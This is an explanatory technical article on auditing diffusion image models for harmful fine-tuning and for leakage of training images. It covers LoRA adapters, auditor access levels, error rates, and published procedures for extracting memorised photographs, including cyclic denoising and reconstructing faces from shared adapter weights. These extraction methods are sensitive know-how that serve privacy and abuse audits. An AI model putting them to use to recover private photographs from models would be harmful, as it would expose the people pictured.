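# Detecting harmful fine-tuning and training-data leakage in diffusion models

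## How diffusion models are trained and adapted, and what an auditor can examine

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney all work this way. Some developers, including the makers of Stable Diffusion, publish their models' weights (the numbers a network learns in training), and anyone who downloads them can train the model further on images they choose. Many people do this so that the model can produce a particular drawing style or cartoon character. Others do it to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which here includes AI-generated material) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real, identifiable adults. A model can also cause harm without anyone intending it, because it sometimes memorizes a training image well enough to produce a near copy, and that image may be a private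 photograph.

An auditor therefore has two questions. Did someone tune this model to produce harmful content? And does it leak its training data?

Platforms that host models, such as Civitai and Hugging Face, mostly ask about fine-tuning, because they have to decide what to do with each upload. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) works through several situations from the UK AI Security Institute. In one, a person suspects from a model's name and description that it generates intimate images of them, and the platform has to verify their removal request. In another, police find a model on a suspect's hard drive and need evidence of what its maker fine-tuned it to do. Data protection authorities ask about training-data leakage. The Irish authority raised it with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national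 regulators. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets a demanding test for treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous. The likelihood of extracting that data, and of obtaining it through queries, must be "insignificant". Courts have also considered leakage in copyright cases.

### Adding noise and learning to predict it

The recipe behind these models comes largely from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts by spoiling images. Take an image x_0, draw random noise ε of the same size, pick a step t between 1 and T, and mix the two:

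x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

The number ᾱ_t comes from a fixed schedule and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000. Under their schedule, at step 100 the image has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. At step 500 the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96. By step 1000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so the image is no longer recognisable.

The network, written ε_θ, receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared gap between the true noise and the predicted noise:

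L = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The average is over training images, steps and draws of noise. The denoising error for a single image is the gap between the true and predicted noise, and many of the tests in later sections use it. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because the mixing formula can be solved for x_0 once x_t and ε are known. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states this equivalence formally.

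Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise present, and the sampler subtracts part of that estimate, then adds a little fresh noise before the next step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, but later samplers need far fewer.

An auditor can measure the denoising error without generating an image. The auditor chooses a picture and a noise step, adds noise to the picture, and compares the network's prediction with the noise they added. If the error is lower than for similar pictures, the picture may have been in the training data. If a fine-tuned model has a lower error than the original model on a whole category of pictures, the fine-tuning data may have included pictures from that category. But at step 1000 the input is almost entirely noise, so any competent network predicts the noise well and the auditor learns little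 about the picture from the error.

### Compressed images, text prompts and guidance

Running diffusion on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, report that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 GPU-days. To reduce this, they use an encoder to shrink each image to a small grid of numbers called a latent. Diffusion happens entirely on latents, and a decoder expands the finished latent into a picture. With a compression factor of 8, a 512×512 image becomes a 64×64 grid. The formulas above still hold, with the latent z_t in place of x_t.

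The decoder runs only once, at the end, so someone auditing for illegal material can run the denoising network and record what happens inside it without decoding an image.

Text enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At each cross-attention layer the network computes a query Q from every position in the latent, and a key K and a value V from every word. It then computes

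S = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors, and passes on the product SV. The entry S_ij is the weight that position i gives to word j. In a picture of a dog on a beach, the positions that will become the dog should draw mostly on "dog".

Prompts steered early models rather weakly, and the standard remedy is the one that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they discarded the prompt at random some of the time, so that a single network learned to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At each generation step the sampler runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

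ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + η·(ε_θ(z_t, p) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅))

Here p is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt, and η is the guidance scale. At η = 1 the formula is the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, images follow the prompt more closely and vary less. The term in brackets shows how strongly a prompt influences the image, and researchers use it to look for memorised images during generation.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

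Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, chosen set of images. It uses the same loss function and changes only the data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a new file as large as the original.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way while working on language models, and it has since become the usual way to customise image models. They froze the original weight matrix W and learned only a correction to it, which they forced to be the product of two thin matrices:

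W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d×r and A is r×k, where the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model, and everything BA contains afterwards comes from the fine-tuning. A 768×768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 32, B and A together have 2×768×32 = 49,152 entries, a twelfth as many.

The saving in file size is larger still. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rank-32 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about 25 MB, compared with roughly 5 GB for the full model, partly because the adapter changes only the attention layers. Mai and colleagues note that people can train adapters from a few images on consumer hardware and share them separately from the base model. Hosting platforms therefore often need to screen small files that do nothing without the base model.

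A LoRA adapter works only when loaded with its base model, so the auditor usually knows which base model to compare it with and can examine the fine-tuning change separately. Users can also add the adapter's update, BA, to the base weights, W, and distribute the sum as an ordinary full-size model. An auditor who has the original W can subtract it to recover the change. Without the original, the auditor has no direct way to tell which part of the merged matrix came from fine-tuning.

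### Levels of access

The tests an auditor can run depend on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access for documentation, code and data. For diffusion models, one more case is worth distinguishing, in which the auditor also has the base model.

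| What the auditor has | Usual name | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: prompts go in, finished images come out | Black-box | Prompting for harmful content; generating many images and searching them for copies of training images; some membership tests |
| Queries that return internal values, such as the predicted noise | Grey-box | Membership tests based on denoising error; some measurements during generation |
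| Full weights | White-box | Everything above, plus probes of activations, methods that use gradients, and analysis of the weights |
| Full weights and the base model | White-box with a reference | Comparison of denoising error or activations before and after fine-tuning; analysis of the weight change alone |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | Direct search for known images; confirmation of suspected copies |

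A membership test is a statistical test of whether a given image was in the training data. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes as it runs. The rows are not in a strict order of increasing access, because an auditor might get a copy of the training set without a working model or, much more often, a working model without the training set.

Grey-box access is harder to classify than the table suggests. *DIME* (2026) defines it for diffusion models as the ability to submit any noised input and step number and receive the predicted noise, without access to weights, gradients or activations. It gives a hosted service as an example of where an attacker might have this access, but a service that takes a prompt and returns a finished picture does not provide it. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the distinction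 as often methodological, because these tests generally assume that the tester runs the model locally and are "grey-box" mainly in that they skip the more computationally intensive gradient analysis. *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the setting realistic for open-weight models, whose developers publish the denoising network, the encoder and the noise schedule. For a text-conditioned model, it also assumes that the tester has the image's caption. In practice, most grey-box results apply to models that an auditor could have inspected internally anyway, and they carry over poorly to closed commercial services.

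*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because querying a system gives concrete evidence of how it behaves. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but think they are far too weak on their own. An auditor cannot try every input and may well miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model is given a particular trigger. An auditor with only black-box access also cannot study a service's model separately from its filters, so a refusal may come from a filter and reveal nothing about what the model itself can do.

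Auditors cannot legally test whether a model produces CSAM by prompting it and inspecting the images. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose. A platform that holds an uploaded adapter and its base model therefore cannot run this simplest test, even though it has nearly complete technical access. This is the main reason so much recent work examines weights and activations.

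Developers of closed models do not want to hand over their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. A data protection authority could in principle use this access to test a commercial image generator for training-data leakage.

Extra queries or computing power can help an auditor more than deeper access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained simulated auditors while varying how far into a model they could see, how many queries they could make, and how large an analysis model they could use. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring unfairness between two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the model's reported answers.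 For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from the first step into the hidden layers, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The study covered small classifiers and language models, so the specific trade-offs may not carry over to image generators. The broader point that audits need data and computing power as well as access probably does, particularly for data, because a classifier that separates harmful adapters from innocent ones needs labelled examples of both, and very few organisations can lawfully hold the harmful ones.

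### Measuring how often a test is wrong

Nearly all these tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a model or image is flagged. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags.

Suppose a test scores seven adapters. The three harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the four harmless ones get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the test flags every adapter that scores above 0.5, it catches two of the three harmful adapters, a recall of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the cutoff to 0.75 eliminates the false positive without lowering recall. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three harmful adapters but leaves the false positive rate at 25%.

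AUROC summarises a test's performance without fixing a cutoff. It is the probability that the test scores a random true case higher than a random innocent one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The seven adapters make twelve pairs of one harmful and one innocent adapter. The harmful adapter scores higher in eleven of these pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. In the remaining pair, the harmful adapter scores 0.4 and the innocent one scores 0.7.

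A test with an AUROC of 0.92 may still be useless for screening. If a platform receives 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful, a test with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 harmful adapters and 999 harmless ones, so about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about ten false alarms. AUROC averages over all cutoffs, including many that no platform would tolerate, and two tests with the same AUROC can differ greatly at low false positive rates. Courts need low false positive rates even more than platforms do. Mai and colleagues stress that membership tests would need high confidence at very low false positive rates before they could support legal enforcement, and that existing tests do not consistently achieve this.

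The size of the evaluation also limits what it can show. If a team tests its detector on 200 benign adapters and sees no false alarms, it has shown only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 1.5%. The detector could still raise up to about 1,500 false alarms in 100,000 uploads.

### Capability, specialisation and memorisation

An auditor might claim that a model can produce abusive images, that someone tuned it to produce them, or that it has memorised one. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

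What an adapter can generate also depends on the prompt, the base model and any other adapters loaded at the same time. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore argue that capability is not an intrinsic property of an adapter. Mai and colleagues similarly observe that several components on a seized device, each harmless alone, may together be able to produce illegal material, and that investigators then have to work out what each one contributed.

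Suriyakumar and colleagues define harmful specialisation narrowly, as whether someone fine-tuned the adapter directly on data from the harmful category. This definition excludes models that became harmful through merging or through combinations of adapters, but it gives a yes-or-no label that a detector can learn to predict from an adapter and its base model. Harmful specialisation is also more relevant than capability to laws that depend on what a generator's maker intended, although it does not establish intent by itself.

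A model has memorised an image when it has stored that image in its weights and can reproduce a near copy. Recovering such an image is called extraction. Mai and colleagues contrast weights with a zip file. A zip file corresponds exactly to the pictures inside it, whereas weights encode a function learned from the whole training set. Whether a particular picture can be recovered from the weights therefore has to be tested, and the answer may differ between pictures in the same model. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a copyright case over Stable Diffusion, the High Court in London found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The EDPB made no general finding about weights and told authorities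 to assess each model case by case.

The three claims can be true in any combination. A general-purpose model may be able to produce explicit images even though nobody tuned it for that. An adapter tuned on a large harmful collection may have memorised none of it. A model with only innocent uses may hold a near copy of someone's passport photo. Membership tests don't exactly match any of the three claims, since an image can be in the training data without the model being able to reproduce it. But a positive result for a known abuse image in a small adapter would be strong evidence of specialisation, if the test's false positive rate is low enough.

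A model's ability to produce explicit images doesn't show that its uploader specialised it for that purpose, though assuming so is probably the most tempting mistake. If a platform prompts an uploaded model and gets an explicit picture of an adult, the base model might have produced much the same picture from the same prompt. Running the test on both models takes little effort, and only the difference between the results is evidence of what the uploader did.

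## Experiments that recover training images from a model

Memorisation is the claim an auditor can demonstrate most directly, by getting the model to produce the image. The best-known procedure comes from Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which later papers usually cite under the name of another author, Nicholas Carlini. They ran it on Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose training images and captions are public. It has five steps:

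1. Choose prompts. The team turned each of the 160 million training images into a vector with CLIP, a network that gives similar pictures similar vectors, and looked for images with many near-duplicates. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, because models memorise duplicated images far more often than others.
2. Generate many images per prompt. They made 500 for each caption, or 175 million in total, starting from different random noise each time.
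3. Look for outputs that cluster. Two runs of the same prompt normally give different pictures. The team flagged a prompt if at least 10 of its 500 outputs were all nearly identical to one another.
4. Compare the flagged outputs with the training images.
5. Check the best candidates by eye.

For step 4 they used pixel distance:

ℓ(a, b) = √(Σ(a_i − b_i)² / d)

Here a_i and b_i are matching pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. The team counted an output as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by a distance of about 0.02. The 0.15 cutoff gave 94 copies. The team then inspected the top 1,000 candidates and found near copies that the cutoff had missed, which raised the total to 109.

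That is about one caption in 3,200, and the captions were chosen because they were likely to produce copies, so the rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users get them. But 58% of the recovered images were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, which is what a data protection authority would worry about.

Extracting a near pixel-perfect copy of a detailed photograph is strong evidence that the model memorised it. A 512×512 image has 786,432 colour values, far more than a dozen-word caption can specify, so the detail must come from the weights. The evidence is weaker for plain images, since any competent model can generate a blue sky that closely matches some training image.

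A failed extraction is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized an image. The auditor may have used the wrong prompt, or the model may reproduce the image in only 5 of 500 attempts, too few for the clustering rule to detect. Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set and recovered none. On Imagen, a larger Google model, they tried only 500 unusual images and recovered three. Each of the three appeared only once in the training data, so duplication makes extraction easier but isn't necessary for it.

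The procedure also requires the training captions for step 1 and the training images for step 4, and an auditor of a closed commercial model typically has neither. Laws against generating CSAM are a further obstacle to step 2 when auditing for that material.

### Three definitions of a copy

Nasr and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow definition of memorisation. When they prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable portrait, but they did not count it as memorised because the nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away.

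Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a broader definition of replication. They counted an output as replicated if any object in it, in the foreground or background, appears identically in a training image, apart from minor variations. Pixel distance can't reliably detect this kind of copying, because a copied sofa in front of a new wall leaves most pixels different. They instead compared embeddings, which are vectors that a network computes to summarise images. A similarity score near 1 means that two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

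Even embeddings work poorly for collages, such as an output that combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. A score that puts the output very close to both photographs must also put the photographs fairly close to each other, though they have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting each vector into chunks and scoring only the best-matching pair of chunks.

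They then gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 random training captions and searched for matches to the outputs. About 170 outputs (1.88%) scored above 0.5 on SSCD, an embedding trained to detect copies, and the team saw a good deal of copying above that level. None of the 9,000 outputs matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt, so an audit that compared each output only with that image would have found no copies.

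The 1.88% figure may be too low or too high as an estimate of everyday copying. The team searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed some copies. But it used training captions as prompts, and these may trigger more copying than the prompts people normally write. For example, the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about 20% of the time.

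*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes a way to pick candidates with much less computation. A single denoising step often produces a recognisable copy of a memorised image, whereas an ordinary prompt gives a blur. One of Webster's tests checks for edges that stay in the same place across four one-step outputs, and needs roughly 2,000 times fewer network evaluations than generating 500 finished images.

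Webster also described "template" copies. Online shops often publish hundreds of versions of one photograph that differ only in carpet colour. The model reproduces the room and varies the carpet, so the output matches no single training image exactly. Webster masked the part that varies and compared the rest.

| Model | Exact copies of the caption's image | Template copies | Exact copies of another training image |
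|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| RealisticVision | 90 | 32 | 15 |

Webster writes that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, although the table lists four. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF removed duplicates before training, which probably explains most of the drop in exact copies. Removing duplicates leaves templates in the data because their versions differ slightly. The figures for the last four models are minimums, since Webster mostly reused prompts that had stood out on Stable Diffusion and tried only about 100 prompts on Midjourney, by hand.

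### Why the cutoff decides the count

Any of these counts would change with a different cutoff. Webster shows a Midjourney output that narrowly misses the pixel cutoff, although the model generates almost the same picture on every run. A slightly different crop can also make an obvious copy miss the cutoff.

A stricter cutoff does not necessarily identify copies more accurately. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and generated about a million images. With a cutoff of 0.05, nearly all the outputs flagged as copies were blue skies and green landscapes. One output that was not a copy was 0.06 from its nearest training image but just as close to many others. A real copy was slightly farther from its nearest image, at 0.07, but more than 0.2 from almost all the others. The team therefore judged each distance relative to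 the output's average distance from its 50 nearest training images. This method identified 1,280 extracted images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

The choice of measure matters at least as much. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) generated 1,826 pictures from prompts that trigger 61 images Stable Diffusion v1.4 is known to have memorised. Pixel distance identified copies of 5 of the 61 images, while SSCD similarity above 0.5 identified copies of 39. The model had mostly stored the images' layout, which pixel distance misses.

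Cutoffs don't transfer between measures. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) combined three embeddings and chose a cutoff of 0.938 because it gave the best accuracy on their set of 200 copied pairs and 1,000 other pairs. That cutoff is not necessarily stricter than the 0.5 used with SSCD. An auditor who reports a number of copies also needs to report the measure and the cutoff, and preferably how often images that aren't copies pass it.

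### Exact tests for memorisation

Majhi and Bagchi mainly object that these counts have no null hypothesis, a precise statement of what the scores would look like if the model had memorised nothing. They propose one null hypothesis for a whole model and another for a single image.

To test a whole model for memorisation, the auditor needs some of its training images and an equal number of held-out images, which come from the same source but were not used in training. Under the null hypothesis that the model has memorised nothing, its outputs may resemble both groups but should not systematically resemble the training images more closely, so the labels "training" and "held-out" are interchangeable.

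The test works by shuffling those labels. The auditor generates samples and computes a statistic S, such as the number of samples very close to a training image minus the number very close to a held-out one. The auditor then pools the real images, relabels them at random B times and recomputes S each time. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with S at least as large as the real S) / (1 + B)

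With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. If the held-out images were chosen at random, a model that has memorised nothing gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever statistic the auditor chose.

An earlier data-copying test lacks this protection. It checks whether samples lie closer to the training set than held-out images do, so it can flag a model that simply generates very typical pictures. Majhi and Bagchi simulated a generator that never saw the training set. The earlier test gave a score of −9.8, which its users would read as overwhelming evidence of copying, while the shuffling test gave p = 0.91.

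They then tried several statistics on 29 small image generators, knowing how much each had copied. Every statistic caught the four models that copied heavily. Of the 24 that copied essentially nothing, the older test flagged 10 when interpreted in the usual way. Under the shuffling test, a statistic based on which real image is nearest to each sample still flagged 7, because some models' samples tend to fall close to training images without reproducing them. Counting only near-duplicates flagged none, and it still detected the copies every time they planted 10 among 500 samples.

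There is nothing to shuffle for a single image, so the second test uses controls. These are training images that the model has not memorised, and the auditor generates pictures from their captions in the same way. Each image's score is the median SSCD similarity between the image and its own outputs, and its p-value depends on how many controls score at least as high:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

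The similarity between a candidate's outputs and random other images is a poor control for the candidate's score. A caption describes its own image, so the outputs resemble that image more than a random one even when the model has memorised nothing. When Majhi and Bagchi used this control on 2,365 images that were not memorised, they got 596 false discoveries. Pooling single outputs from many captions also caused problems, because it made the control scores look about three times less variable than they really are.

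With 300 proper controls, the test certified 36 of the 61 known images at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The false-discovery rate is the expected share of mistakes among the certified images, here at most about two of the 36, and differs from the false positive rate. To set the cutoff, the test ranked the p-values from smallest to largest and found the largest k for which the kth p-value was at most 0.05·k/61. Scoring each image by its best output instead of its median output raised the number certified to about 46, because some images appear only occasionally.

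The same experiment shows why a failed extraction is weak evidence against memorization. When the team inserted four random words into each prompt, the number of certified images fell from 36 to 11, even though the weights were the same.

The tests need the training images and can only confirm or reject candidates someone has already listed. Stable Diffusion has no random held-out split, so the whole-model test is exact there only if the chosen controls are a fair match. One of the team's own checks suggested they were not. The single-image results come from 61 images and three closely related models. Despite these limits, this approach looks like the right standard for a regulator, who would have to defend a number against a developer's experts.

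### Newer models, and extraction without prompts

Much of the 2026 research still uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, and there is little evidence on newer systems. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) includes ten images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised. Chen and colleagues found only about 25 near-exact copies for their 1,200 test pairs. They say it is hard to get modern models to produce such copies, though the newest model they tested was Stable Diffusion 2.1.

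Developers can run the procedure themselves, since they have the training data. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports such a test, with the same 350,000 captions and 500 images per caption as the original design. Removing near-duplicates from the training data cut the number of potentially memorised images fivefold. The test used small models trained for the purpose, so the result supports the data cleaning but doesn't give a count for the released model.

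*Frame by Familiar Frame* (2024) found that several video models assembled scenes from memorised foregrounds and backgrounds. Some of its examples came from the models' own project websites, so they don't show how often this happens. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) recovered training clips from the RaMViD model without prompts, and found that video models can also memorise still images from their training data.

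Unconditional models take no prompt, so an auditor cannot use one to guide what they generate. *Extracting Training Data from Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced SIDE, a method that generates many images, groups similar ones, and uses the groups as substitute labels to guide further generation.

In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recover training images without using prompts, labels or training data. They add a controlled amount of noise to a picture, let the model denoise it, and repeat the process on the result thousands of times. When they started from an unrelated photograph, Stable Diffusion v1.4 eventually produced a room with a yellow chair, which persisted for more than 2,000 cycles before changing to a room with a white sofa. A reverse image search found both rooms on shopping sites, and earlier work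 by Somepalli's group had traced them to duplicated training images. The experiments took less than 1,000 GPU-hours in total.

An image that persists is only a candidate for a memorised training image, because with too little noise the process also settles on blank images or simple patterns that are clearly not memorised. A further check on prompted images looks promising. The researchers removed the prompt and continued the cycles. A memorised portrait persisted for another 1,000 cycles in four of five runs, while an "Abbey Road album cover" that never matched the real one disappeared within a few cycles.

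Sharma and Martiniani don't report how many images they recovered in total, so it's hard to compare their yield with earlier methods. Confirming that a recovered image was in the training data is a bigger problem for privacy audits. Reverse image search works for a furniture advert that appears all over the web, but it won't find a private photograph. An auditor would still need access to the training set or confirmation from the person in the picture.

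### Fine-tuned models and adapters

A fine-tuned model might seem easier to extract from, because someone trained it on perhaps ten images. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, use the base model to isolate what those images added. They treat the fine-tuned model as a blend of the base model and the new data, and exaggerate the difference between the two noise predictions:

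ε_q = ε_ft + (w − 1)·(ε_ft − ε_base)

Here ε_ft and ε_base are the predictions of the fine-tuned and base models, and w sets the strength. This works like classifier-free guidance, with the base model in place of the empty prompt. The team generated 50 pictures for every training image, grouped similar ones, and kept the most central picture from each group.

Success is reported at two SSCD cutoffs, 0.7 for a strict match and 0.6 for a loose one. DreamBooth, in the table below, is a fine-tuning method that updates most of a model's weights.

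| Training images | DreamBooth, strict | DreamBooth, loose | LoRA, strict | LoRA, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, 10 per artist | 6% | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| Photographs of objects, 4–6 per object | 25% | 45% | 4% | 18% |
| Ten public models from Hugging Face | 13% | 38% | 2% | 11% |

The paper's summary says the method recovers about 20% of training images "in most cases". For LoRA adapters, the strict figure is between 1% and 4%, with the paintings at the low end (about two images out of 200). The method also requires the auditor to know the training captions and roughly how many images to look for, and it recovers less as the training set grows. Failing to extract images from an adapter is therefore almost no evidence about what its maker trained it on.

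A fine-tuned model can reproduce images that its base model memorised, so an image extracted from it may not come from the fine-tuning data. RealisticVision, a community fine-tune in Webster's table, reproduced training images that Stable Diffusion 1 had memorised. Majhi and Bagchi certified 30 memorised images in a later version of RealisticVision, and 29 of them were among the 36 they had certified in Stable Diffusion v1.4. An auditor should therefore try the same extraction on the base model.

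In *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, Yao (2024) built a type of autoencoder that reconstructs private images from the weights of shared adapters trained on pictures of faces. The method does not require prompting the model, and Yao found that existing privacy defences did not prevent it.

A reconstruction can show the right person without being a near copy of any photograph, so someone has to judge the likeness, and automated scores are unreliable for this. Mai and colleagues describe a study that used a similarity cutoff to match synthetic faces to real faces in training data. It found matches in every dataset, but some of the matched images had no visible face. An auditor relying on a reconstructed face would want to know how often the same method produces an equally good likeness of that person from adapters trained on other people.

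## Why models memorise, and the signs of it during generation

A diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly could only produce copies of its training images. Real models mostly produce new images, and the reasons for this help explain which training images a model is likely to copy. When a model does copy, its internal values are often unusual from the first few steps of generation. An auditor who can read those values can screen a prompt with a small fraction of the computation needed to generate 500 images from it.

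### The perfect denoiser

Training pushes the network towards the prediction with the smallest average squared error. For a given noisy image, that prediction is the average of the clean images it could have come from, weighted by how probable each one is.

Suppose the training set consists of n images, x_1 to x_n. If the noisy image x_t came from x_i, then by the mixing formula the noise was (x_t − √ᾱ_t·x_i)/√(1−ᾱ_t). Large values of Gaussian noise are exponentially less likely than small ones, so each training image gets a weight of

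w_i ∝ exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t·x_i‖² / 2(1−ᾱ_t))

After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, the perfect denoiser's estimate of the clean image is

x̂_0 = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n

In a simple example, two "images" are the single numbers +1 and −1, and the noisy value is 0.5. Early in generation, when ᾱ_t = 0.1, the noisy value could easily have come from either image, so the weight on +1 is about 0.59 and the estimate is about 0.17, near the middle. Late in generation, when ᾱ_t = 0.9, the weight on +1 is above 0.999 and the estimate is almost exactly +1.

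With real pictures, too, the estimate at high noise is a blur of the whole training set, and by the last step it is a single training image. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that this denoiser inevitably recreates training images unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of values in each image, and no real training set is anywhere near that large.

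### Why most outputs are not copies

Bonnaire and colleagues trained small networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces and checked their outputs for copies throughout training. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

The networks began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began to copy training images after roughly 300 steps for every image in the set. With 1,024 images, a network therefore produces good faces and no copies between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. By the same figures, a network trained on fewer than around 330 images starts copying before it produces good faces.

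Copying still began later with larger training sets when the team used every image at every step, so the delay is not only due to the network seeing each image less often. Their explanation is that the perfect denoiser for a finite set is very jagged at low noise, because its estimate jumps from one training image to the next. Networks learn smooth functions first. A smooth approximation is close to the correct denoiser for faces in general, and the network learns the jumps only after much longer training. If the training set is large enough, the network lacks the capacity to fit the jumps at all. Larger networks started copying sooner.

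I would trust the pattern more than the numbers.

 

The networks had between 1 and 16 million parameters, far fewer than Stable Diffusion, and the main experiments used a simpler training algorithm than most developers use. The same two stages appeared on synthetic data with Adam, the more common algorithm, but after far fewer steps.

### Duplicates, specific prompts and small training sets

Training time and dataset size don't explain why a model trained on billions of images copies one particular sofa. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) look instead at each image's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways the image can change slightly and still be something the model would generate. A photograph of a street has many, since every car and cloud could move. If the number is zero, the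 model can only produce an exact copy. If it is small but not zero, the model can vary a detail such as the carpet while the rest of the room stays the same, which is the "template" copying that Webster described.

The number can be too low for two reasons. The model may overfit, allowing less variation than the real data has. Or the data itself may have little variation at that point, in which case even a model that fits it correctly will copy. Duplicated images cause this second problem. Cleaning the data will fix it, but training the model better won't. Comparing how well the model fits training images and held-out ones won't detect this kind of copying either.

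Duplicates in the training set shift the perfect denoiser's weights towards the duplicated example. If the training set contains 100 copies of +1 and one of −1, the weight on +1 in the earlier example rises from 0.59 to 0.99 at ᾱ_t = 0.1. Even a noisy value of −0.5, which is closer to −1, gives +1 a weight of 0.99.

Specific prompts raise the risk because they limit the average to images that match them. If only one training image has a certain caption, that image gets nearly all the weight from the start. Ross and colleagues prove more generally that adding a prompt can never increase the local dimension of the data. Simple images are also at risk because few of their details can vary.

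Researchers disagree about whether to call all of this memorisation. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) doesn't treat copying as undesirable when the subject has little variation, and puts duplicates in a separate category. The distinction matters little to a data protection authority, because a person whose photograph the model reproduces is exposed either way.

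Copying may also come in degrees. According to *Losing dimensions* (2024), a model loses variation in the most prominent features of an image first and in the finer details later, so it passes through a stage between generating new images and copying exactly. An auditor who searches only for exact copies would miss that stage.

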